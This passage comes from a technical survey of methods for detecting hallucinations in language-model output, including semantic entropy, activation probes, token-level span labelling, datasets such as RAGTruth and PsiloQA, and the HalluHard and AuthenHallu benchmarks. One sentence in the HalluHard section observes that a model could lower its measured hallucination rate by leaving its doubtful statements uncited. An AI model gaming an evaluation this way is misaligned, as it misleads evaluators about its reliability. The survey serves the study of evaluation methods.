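The graph method merges the claims from all the samples into one list and links each claim to the biographies that entail it. A claim's score depends on how central it is in this graph.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. In comparisons of claims with sampled answers, increasing the number of samples from one to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy, which needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

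Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a probe that replaces repeated sampling once training is finished. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained the probe to predict that label from the activations for a single answer, so the method needs no human labels. The probe also worked, slightly less well, on the activations from just before the model began its answer.

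On types of question absent from the training data, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). They did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They also require access to the model's activations, which companies do not normally provide for closed models. The "long" answers in this study were single sentences of about 100 characters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the probes would work on biographies.

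### Errors that repeat and correct answers that vary

All these methods assume that a model varies its answer when it doesn't know. If its training data often gave 1935 for Curie's death, all the samples might give 1935 too. The entropy would then be 0, and the false claim would go unlabelled. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant to catch only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and not errors that the model repeats consistently.

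Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. This follows almost directly from the definition, since answers with the same meaning have no semantic entropy. Some scores are worse than guessing because correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the repeated errors.

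As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Comparing sampled answers therefore misses a larger share of the errors made by the bigger models in these families.

Word probabilities are one possible backup when the sampled answers repeat the same error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that a model could repeat a wrong answer while giving it a low probability. But in Tan and colleagues' tests, word probabilities detected these self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63.

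Using a second model is more promising, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained one probe on the original model's activations and another on a second model's activations as it processed the same answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, combining the two raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs training answers labelled right or wrong.

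Sampling can also flag correct answers. Suppose three of the five answers about Curie say "4 July 1934" and two say "1934". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers form two groups. The entropy is 0.67, higher than the 0.50 for four answers of 1934 and one of 1935, even though all five answers are correct. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998, and semantic entropy flagged the answer. For biographies, they use a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would put the two Curie dates in the same group.

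Other researchers have replaced entailment with a similarity score. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples of correct answers that fail the two-way test because they present the same information in a different order. It instead compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that some retrievers also use. It is unclear whether this improves grouping. When *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groups with human ones on several measures, entailment scored 0.61 to 0.89 and an embedding method scored 0.60 to 0.88. Similarity scores could also miss real conflicts, since "She died in 1934" and "She died in 1935" differ by only one digit. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses similarity both within and between groups and reports better detection than semantic entropy, but it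 did not test answers of several sentences.

### Tests on long answers

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared these methods on 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about science and geography. The ranges below are AUROC for single claims across five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o:

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
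| Compare each claim with ten sampled answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Best graph method | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Ask the model how confident it is | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Semantic entropy, one question per claim | 0.59–0.63 | 0.54–0.57 |

Semantic entropy did worst, although it needs far more calls than the simple comparison. One reason is that small claims are hard to turn into good questions. For "Katherine Ryan was an actor", an obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so correct answers will differ and the true claim will look unsupported. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and six questions for each, so the test may understate how well their version works. Another limitation is that the reference labels came from Gemini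 2.5 Flash reading Wikipedia rather than from people.

Even the better methods make many mistakes when they have to give a yes-or-no label. In the same study, about 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, and removing the most suspicious half raised this to about 90%. For every 100 claims, the filter therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false ones but also 27 of the 72 true ones, a false alarm rate of nearly 40%. Such a filter may help produce a shorter, more accurate biography, but its flags are poor labels because more than half of the flagged claims were true.

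Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, tested whether sampling is worth its cost. Llama 3 8B answered questions from LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 subjects, and also wrote biographies. The researchers split the answers into claims and labelled them with the help of Google searches. They then measured balanced accuracy:

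| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a probability that the claim is correct | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| Ask "true or false?" | 69.9 | 72.3 |
| Ask the model to reason, then answer "true" or "false" | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| Probe trained on labelled claims | 74.4 | 77.0 |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled claims | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| RATE-FT | 79.6 | 80.9 |

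Sampling twenty extra answers did no better than asking the model once whether the claim was true. RATE-FT, Qin and colleagues' own method, came first. It fine-tunes the model on labelled claims with explanations and on questions made from the same claims. The LongFact test set had only about 270 claims, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but RATE-FT also came first with three other models.

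Word probabilities had been useful for labelling GPT-3's passages but did no better than guessing on LongFact. Qin and colleagues suggest that in long answers these probabilities reflect how a model words a claim more than whether the claim is right.

The trained detectors in this table label new answers without outside evidence, but their training labels relied on search results. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, while probes trained on labels from web searches reached 0.87 to 0.90.

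## Marking the exact words that are unsupported

Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score each word of an answer, which required training answers with a label on every word. Extracted claims reword the answer, so a system that marks words has to work on the original text.

### From a quotation to labelled words

Usually, a judge quotes the unsupported text. A program then searches the answer for each quotation and labels the matching tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model processes). For the Curie answer, the judge might return only "1935".

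The quotation has to match the answer exactly, but judges often alter it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four models quote the mistakes in mathematical solutions. On average, 64% of the quotations matched word for word, ranging from 27% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for GPT-4.1. The mismatches were mostly in formulas and paragraph breaks. Another model, o4-mini, then corrected the quotations in up to three rounds, which raised the share of exact matches to 98%.

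Obeso and colleagues discard quotations that do not exactly match text in the answer. This also removes text that the judge invented, such as a remark about an investor whom the answer never mentioned. An exact match can still be ambiguous. If "1935" appears twice in an answer and is correct only once, the quotation alone does not show which occurrence is wrong.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) avoids this ambiguity by having GPT-4o copy the whole answer with tags around the hallucinated words. A program then removes the tags and rejects the copy if the remaining text differs from the original.

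Labels can also be wrong because the program reads only part of the judge's output. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that listed "The magazine issued an apology" as hallucinated but explained below the list that the source supports it. The program read only the list, so the label stayed. They estimate that this affected 1.7% of nearly 3,000 flagged spans.

A trained detector labels each token directly, so it needs no quotations. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses three labels, for tokens that begin a hallucinated span, continue one or lie outside any span. TokenHD, built by Min, Pang and colleagues, gives each token a probability of being hallucinated, marks tokens that score above 0.5 and joins neighbouring marked tokens into spans.

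Researchers also need a rule for spans that cover only part of a word. Suppose somebody marks only the "35" in "1935" as unsupported, because Curie did die in the 1900s. Bar-Shalom and colleagues label every token that a span touches, so they would label the whole year if it were a single token. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) labels a word only if more than half of it lies inside the span. The "35" is exactly half of "1935", so the year would count as correct.

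### Where a span begins and ends

Span boundaries vary partly because annotators have different aims. An annotator correcting "She died in 1935" would mark "1935", the only part that has to change. An annotator looking for the false statement might mark "died in 1935" or the whole sentence, because a year by itself is neither true nor false.

The usual measure of agreement is span overlap, or intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of characters that two annotators marked, then

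$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here is the overlap between an annotator who marks "1935" and four others:

| Other annotator's span | Characters both marked | Characters either marked | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in 1935" | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| "died in 1935" | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| "She died in 1935" | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| "1867" (the birth year) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The first three found the same error, but their scores range from 0.25 to 0.57. Some studies report F1 over characters or words instead. For a single answer, F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$ when both use the same units, so an IoU of 0.33 corresponds to an F1 of 0.50. Neither IoU nor F1 shows whether a low score comes from missed errors or from different boundaries.

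Some errors have no obvious location. Obeso and colleagues asked for the shortest possible spans, containing only a name, date or other specific detail. They still got phrases such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real but the statement about it may be false. Half of their spans had five tokens or fewer, but about a tenth had more than 13. Omissions are even harder to locate because there are no words to mark.

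### Labels from people, and from models that people check

*RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers in which people marked the words that a given source contradicts or does not support. The answers summarise news, respond to questions or describe data records. Two people labelled each answer. Rykov and colleagues report that the labels were 91.8% consistent for whole answers but only 78.8% for the marked spans, and estimate that labelling the question-answering part cost about $3,000, or roughly 50 cents per answer.

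*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) saved labour by having GPT-4 label answers first and people correct the results. Each sentence gets one of four labels: supported, contradicted, unverifiable or containing no facts. The annotator also copies out the relevant evidence and writes a correction, which shows which words were wrong. Doing all this by hand typically takes 20 minutes per answer. The dataset has about 12,000 sentences in English and Chinese. GPT-4's labels agreed with the human ones 90% of the time for supported sentences and 76% for unverifiable ones.

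Ji and colleagues use these labels to argue that hallucinations accumulate. In the English answers, a sentence had a 59% chance of being hallucinated if an earlier sentence was, and a 15% chance otherwise. However, the answers came from two models, one with a reference document and a weaker one without. Hallucinated sentences would cluster in the weaker model's answers even if no error led to another, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

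In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the ANAH labels and used it to label more answers. They then trained a new version on the larger set and repeated the process. For each sentence, the model decides whether there is anything to check, then extracts the relevant evidence, then chooses a label. It does this several times, and they keep the most common label.

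| Annotator | Sentences in training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ANAH | 12,188 | 84.9% |
| After adding answers from 13 more models | 209,241 | 88.2% |
| After adding new topics | 822,520 | 89.6% |
| GPT-4 | – | 87.0% |

Labelling the final 196,930 answers by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take over 65,000 hours. Retraining between rounds raised the final accuracy, which was only 86.4% when the first version labelled all the new data.

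GPT-4 drafted the test labels, and Gu and colleagues note that people tended not to change them. This probably raises GPT-4's score and may also help the trained annotator, which learned from labels made in the same way. On HaluEval, a separate dataset of right and wrong answers, the final annotator scored 81.5% and GPT-4 65.1%, so the improvement is not limited to ANAH's labels.

### Span labels without human correction

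Rykov and colleagues built the PsiloQA dataset mostly with GPT-4o, which writes questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Various other models then answer the questions without seeing the passages, so they make many natural errors. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and tags the words that conflict with them. Automatic filters remove refusals, subjective questions and badly formed tags. The final dataset has about 70,000 labelled answers, and the GPT-4o labelling cost an estimated $535, or less than a cent per answer.

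Three people independently marked 100 of the English answers. The average overlap between two people was 76.8%, and the overlap between people and GPT-4o was 71.0%. For the second figure, the researchers merged the three people's marks, counting a character if anyone had marked it. The merged spans can be longer than any one person's, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4o seems to come fairly close to human agreement. This task is easier than most because GPT-4o already has the right answer and does not need to search for evidence.

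In Obeso and colleagues' method, Claude 4 Sonnet reads a long answer, picks out entities such as names, dates and citations, and looks them up on the web. It labels each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the last two count as hallucinated. The researchers used this method to build most of a training set of about 25,000 answers from five models. They call it expensive and have published the labels for others to reuse.

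One person independently checked 50 of the spans and agreed with Claude on 84%. With so few spans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. This check did not cover errors that Claude never picked out, so the researchers measured those by rewriting Wikipedia passages and inserting 904 factual errors. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it labelled. It correctly labelled every span it picked out that contained an inserted error, so all 175 misses were errors it never selected for checking.

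TokenHD labels mathematics and code, where a hallucination is a mistake in the reasoning and there is no source to check against. Four relatively cheap models each check every solution several times and quote the mistakes. Averaging the results gives every token a score between 0 and 1, with more weight given to the models that best match a small set of reference labels. TokenHD leaves out solutions with a wrong final answer but no marked mistake. About 49,000 mathematical solutions remained for training.

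Token F1, measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3, rose from 60.2 with equal weights to 78.2 with learned weights. Using only the two strongest of the four models gave 78.8, so the two weaker ones added nothing by this measure.

The human check was less demanding than PsiloQA's. Raters saw finished labels and scored them for accuracy and completeness, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average score was 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. The raters therefore found the labels reasonable, but the check did not test whether people working alone would mark the same words. It also covered only the reference labels used for testing, not the cheaper training labels.

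### Detectors that run without a judge

Once the labels exist, a small model can learn to reproduce them in a single pass. Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a model with 307 million parameters, to read a passage, a question and an answer and label each token. On PsiloQA's English test answers, its labels had a 70.7% overlap with GPT-4o's. The overlap was 40.0% for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, prompted with three examples, and 25.8% for a version of FActScore that mapped its claim labels back onto words. The comparison favours mmBERT because it had learned where GPT-4o tends to begin and end a span.

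A fairer test uses labels made by people, such as those in Mu-SHROOM, a collection of answers in 14 languages. On its English part, mmBERT reached an overlap of 58.5% after training on PsiloQA's English answers and 40.3% after training on RAGTruth's question-answering part. On two other test sets, the difference was less than 3 percentage points. PsiloQA takes its answers from the same models as Mu-SHROOM, which may explain much of its advantage there.

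TokenHD detectors have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. On incorrect solutions from four mathematics benchmarks, the smallest had a token F1 of 61 to 65, compared with 51 to 56 for QwQ-32B, one of the models that supplied its training labels. A detector can outperform one of these models because it is trained on their combined labels. On correct solutions, the smallest detector did worse than QwQ-32B, wrongly marking 5% to 11% of tokens compared with less than 1%.

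Probes are smaller still because they reuse the computation of the model that writes the answer. Obeso and colleagues' simplest probe takes the activations $h_i$ for token $i$ from a layer near the end of the model and computes

$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens.

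Training has to deal with spans that are longer than the error. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, and telling the probe that "born" is hallucinated would confuse it. The quantity to minimise is therefore a mixture:

$$L=(1-\omega)\,L_{\text{token}}+\omega\,L_{\text{max}}$$

$L_{\text{token}}$ compares every token's score with its label. $L_{\text{max}}$ compares only the highest score in each span with the span's label, so a hallucinated span needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a supported span must score low. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first gets feedback on every token and later mainly on the highest-scoring token in each span.

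At a false alarm rate of 10%, this probe detected 65% of the hallucinated entities in long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. A version that also trained small additions to the model's weights detected 72%, and semantic entropy detected 39%. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, so the expensive labels for long text seem necessary.

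Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes reliable enough for real products. They tested a system that stops and declines to answer when a token's score is too high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

### What detectors inherit from their labels

A detector also learns its annotator's mistakes. Obeso and colleagues limit the damage by giving tokens inside labelled spans ten times the weight of other tokens, so the penalty for flagging an error that Claude overlooked is small. But their test labels came from the same process, so a probe can score higher by repeating Claude's mistakes. Scores barely changed when Claude Opus 4 relabelled some of the test answers, but a related model may well make the same mistakes.

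Bar-Shalom and colleagues used the open model Qwen2.5-32B to label RAGTruth-style answers from three more models, then examined 220 of the flagged spans. Most were real errors. The false alarms were mainly in question answering and descriptions of data records. In one case, Qwen flagged a restaurant's free Wi-Fi as unsupported, although the record listed it. Detectors trained on such labels could learn to flag accurate lists.

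A detector's accuracy also depends on which answers it was trained on. TokenHD was trained on solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Its largest version had a token F1 of 64.6 on that model's solutions to one benchmark, but 41.4 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions to the same benchmark. Adding Gemini solutions to the training data raised the F1 on Gemini's solutions only to 42.5. For code, more varied training data helped much more, raising F1 from 49.4 to 73.6 on one benchmark.

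Detectors also tend to mark hallucinations about as often as they occur in the training data. *SHAM-Bench* reports that a detector trained on RAGTruth's summaries, where errors are rare, marks too little in other summaries, while one trained on PsiloQA marks too much. It also reports that 96% of PsiloQA's training answers contain a hallucination, though Rykov and colleagues' own count of 14,000 clean answers implies about 80%. Either figure is far above the rate in most of the test data.

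### How well detectors find spans across tasks

*SHAM-Bench* brings together 6,461 human-labelled examples from six datasets, including RAGTruth and the English part of Mu-SHROOM. They cover six tasks. This table gives the F1 for marked words:

| Detector | Questions, no source | Questions with a source | Data records | Biographies | Summaries | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
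| Trained on RAGTruth (13 billion parameters) | 0.367 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.402 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.498 |
| LettuceDetect, also trained on RAGTruth | 0.324 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.198 | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.482 |
| FAVA, trained on synthetic errors | 0.319 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.411 | 0.381 |
| Trained on PsiloQA | 0.338 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 0.239 |

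The detector in the top row leads because much of the test data resembles its training data. RAGTruth supplies all the examples for two of the tasks (questions with a source and data records) and some of the summaries. The detector scores 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries, but only 0.357 and 0.323 on those from the other two datasets. On the three tasks with no RAGTruth examples, it averages 0.37 and GPT-5-mini averages 0.45. GPT-5-mini's scores also vary least between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the detector. GPT-5-mini, the prompted judge, is therefore the safer choice for a new kind of text, although it costs more to run than a small detector.

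GPT-5-mini's score fell to 0.425 when it did not reason before answering. Reasoning made a larger difference for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, raising its score from 0.298 to 0.442. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often marked words in answers that contained no errors.

Even the best averages are only about 0.5, partly because of differences in where spans start and end. GPT-5-mini marked at least one word in 74.9% of the 10,066 human spans, but its spans were often much longer or shorter than the human ones, by an average of 23 words when too long and 31 when too short.

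That leaves 2,524 human spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely. GPT-5.4 sorted them by cause and attributed 64% to mistakes by the human annotators. It classed most of the rest as subtle errors, such as a generalisation that goes slightly beyond the source. If this classification is right, about 16% of all the human spans in the benchmark are wrong, and the detectors are better than their scores suggest. However, no person checked it, and GPT-5.4 may fail to recognise some of the same unsupported content as GPT-5-mini, since OpenAI made both models.

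## Labelling conversations of several turns

In a conversation, an answer can be a single word or number that makes sense only alongside earlier messages. Suppose that after the Curie answer, which wrongly gives her death year as 1935, the user asks how old she was when she died. The model replies "67". An annotator first has to rewrite this as a standalone claim, "Marie Curie was 67 when she died", taking the topic from the question and the name from the previous answer.

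The claim is false, because Curie died at 66. Whether an annotator notices the error depends on the evidence it uses. The table also shows the reply "68" from the earlier example, which a model would get by subtracting 1867 from 1935.

| Evidence | Dates it gives | Possible ages | "67" | "68" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous answer | 1867 to 1935 | 67 or 68 | consistent | consistent |
| The source passage | 1867 to 1934 | 66 or 67 | neither supported nor contradicted | contradicted |
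| A web page with full dates | 7 November 1867 to 4 July 1934 | 66 | contradicted | contradicted |

An annotator that checks only for consistency with the conversation would pass both replies. The source passage rules out 68 but not 67. A careless judge might subtract 1867 from 1934, get 67 and label the false claim as supported.

Earlier answers help show what a claim means but are poor evidence that it is true. An annotator can avoid treating them as evidence by using the conversation only to rewrite the claim, then checking the rewritten claim against outside evidence.

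Whether a user's message can support a claim in the answer depends on the kind of fact. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal chatbot that drafted a notice containing an email address the user had given earlier. The detector flagged the address because it did not appear in the retrieved legal documents. For personal details like this, the conversation is the only possible evidence. But if a user writes "since Curie died in 1935", the message shows only what the user believes, and a model that repeats the date is still wrong, because Marie Curie died in 1934.

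Contradictions between turns are easier to notice, because an annotator can find them without outside evidence. If a model gives 1935 as the year of an event in one answer and 1934 in the next, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. An annotator that always flagged the later answer would penalise the model whenever it corrected itself.

### Checking citations in HalluHard

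HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, makes long conversations easier to check by telling the model, with every question, to cite sources next to the claims they support. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Each conversation has three turns. After the opening question, a second language model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and writing a follow-up question.

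A cited claim can fail because the reference is wrong or because the source exists but does not support the claim. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the project's website, gives an example of the second failure. In the second turn of a conversation about testing for hallucinations, a model recommends SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and cites the right paper. It adds that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the answers must not change over time. A check that only confirmed that the paper exists would miss this error.

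The judge for the legal, research and medical questions works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation, keeping the reference together with what the answer attributes to it.
2. A planner writes a search query, reads five results and decides whether it needs more. It can search up to five times.
3. The system downloads the most promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per search. It keeps the passages closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
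4. The judge, GPT-5-mini, gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. If it can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

A claim counts as hallucinated if either its reference or its content fails. In the legal prompt, the reference fails if any detail of the citation is wrong, such as the year or a page number, and the content fails if the source only partly supports the description. Admissions of uncertainty do not count as hallucinations, nor do claims whose source the judge cannot open for technical reasons.

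The first step ignores claims without a citation, so the rate covers only part of each answer. A model could lower its rate by leaving its most doubtful statements uncited.

### Rates and what they measure

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three areas with citations and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per area. For coding, they judged all 600 answers from the 200 conversations. These are the hallucination rates for some of the models, in percent:

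| Model | Research | Medical | Legal | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.6 | 88.1 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
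| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

All the models date from August to December 2025, so the table does not describe current ones. The project's site gives a figure of about 30% for the two configurations with web search, which is about right for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2 (38.2%). The averages mix two units, because the coding column gives the share of whole answers with an error and the other columns give the share of claims with one.

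A rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the statements are false. It means that the judge did not find the cited source to exist exactly as cited and to support the whole statement. For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting this from the total leaves the claims with a correct reference but unsupported content:

| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported content | Total |
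|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references for both models. It reduced unsupported content much less, especially for GPT-5.2. Among claims with a correct reference, the share with unsupported content fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

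This difference may partly reflect the types of sources each model cited. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. A judge that checked only whether references exist would have rated the two models almost equally.

### Errors that carry over

Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns for the legal, research and medical questions. They argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In research conversations with seven models, they counted how many wrong references from the first turn came up again. Overall, 137 of 1,860 did, or about 7%, and the share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

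These repeats show that errors carry over, but they are probably too few to explain the whole rise. Models can also build on an error without citing the same source again, as the Curie example shows, and this count would miss such cases. Another possible cause is that later questions are harder. The model playing the user is prompted for "specific and focused" legal questions, and answering these may require details that the tested model lacks. A cleaner test would be to pose the same follow-up question after a correct first answer and after a wrong one.

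In coding conversations, the rate fell with each turn. Fan and colleagues suggest that these conversations start with a broad request, such as building a program, and narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent things.

The way they label code may add to this fall. Checking one function call at a time does not work well, because the function may be defined elsewhere in the answer, and a web search for it would find nothing. The judge therefore checks the whole answer for nonexistent packages, nonexistent imports, and calls to nonexistent functions or options. One such error is enough to flag the answer. A short fix in the third turn has fewer places for an error than a full program in the first, so the rate could fall even if each line were as error-prone as before.

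The coding prompt contains the whole answer but not the earlier turns, so a function that the model defined in the first turn and used in the third could look invented.

### How far people agreed with the judge

Two postgraduate students independently extracted and labelled the claims in ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The automatic extractor found all 120 claims that both students had found. It also found seven valid claims that one or both had missed, and made one mistake. For the claims they had in common, Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the students' consensus:

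| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

In about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE's search snippets contained too little text. In the other half, the judges disagreed because one was stricter than the other about differences in wording. The students also disagreed about wording. One wanted a claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words.

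HalluHard's judge was sometimes too strict about trivial details. It rejected a citation to pages 637–644 because the article runs to page 645, although the students accepted it. Readers who care about invented sources would probably not count this as a hallucination.

With about 120 claims, the judge leads the OpenAI model by roughly four claims and SAFE by about seven. The margin of error on 87.9% is around 6 percentage points, and probably more because the claims come from only ten answers.

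Fan and colleagues also report plain agreement instead of kappa. The figures are encouraging, but they don't show how often the judge misses an unsupported claim or rejects a supported one.

In a second check, one person reviewed the judge's decisions on 100 legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. This is an easier test for the judge than independent labelling, because the person saw its verdicts first. The person still found both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. For example, the judge had rejected a real appeals court ruling because its search could not confirm the page numbers. It had also accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks, although the cited ruling, about the name "Fish-Fri", did not state that rule. The medical and coding questions had no such check.

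The judge is cheap compared with ten hours of student work. Searches for the ten answers cost about $0.11, or roughly a tenth of a cent per claim, and GPT-5-mini accounted for most of the remaining cost. In total, the judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search and took about as long. At the same rate, searches for the 4,500 legal, research and medical claims from one tested model would cost about $4.

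### Where labelled conversations come from

Researchers need conversations with trustworthy labels to test annotators, and they have obtained them in several ways. The quickest is to have a model write errors on request. HalluDial prompts GPT-4 to write hallucinated replies, so the dataset's builders know in advance which replies should contain errors. However, these errors may differ from those that models make when answering normally.

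In *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead let language models produce dialogues without asking for errors, and people then labelled the results. The labels cover false statements, incoherence and self-contradiction. FineDialFact also tests whether models can find hallucinations that people have labelled in dialogues. KnowMT-Bench avoids labelling every answer by comparing the model's answers with a reference answer and a list of required facts. This method is easier to repeat for new models, but it suits questions with known answers better than open-ended conversation.

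In HalluHard, a language model plays the user, and its polite, well-formed follow-ups may not resemble what people type. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built the AuthenHallu dataset from real users' conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. They chose 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two answers. To make labelling manageable, they left out very short and very long questions and most requests for stories or code. The conversations are therefore simpler than everyday use as a whole.

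Three people independently labelled the first 200 conversations. They agreed only moderately on whether an answer contained a hallucination (Fleiss' kappa of 0.591), and the lead annotator settled the disagreements. One person then labelled the other 200, so the reliability of those labels is unknown.

Of the 800 answers, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination by the study's broad definition:

| Type | Meaning | Answers |
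|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | conflicts with facts about the world | 157 |
| Input-conflicting | conflicts with what the user asked | 85 |
| Context-conflicting | conflicts with other parts of the conversation | 9 |

The second type includes failures that claim checking can't detect. In one case, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamines are. Every claim in such an answer could be true, and many people would consider it a sensible way to avoid the question. Without this type, the rate falls from 31.4% to 20.8%.

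Only nine answers in AuthenHallu were context-conflicting. At least one of these conflicts was within a single answer, in which the model's steps in a calculation about the price of a bat and a ball were inconsistent. AuthenHallu therefore provides very little evidence of how well annotators find contradictions between turns. Conversations with only two answers also give a model few chances to contradict itself.

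### Models as detectors in real conversations

Ren and colleagues asked six open models whether each answer contained a hallucination, without giving them any search results. In one version, the model saw each question and answer alone. In the other, it also saw the first question and answer when it judged the second. All figures are percentages:

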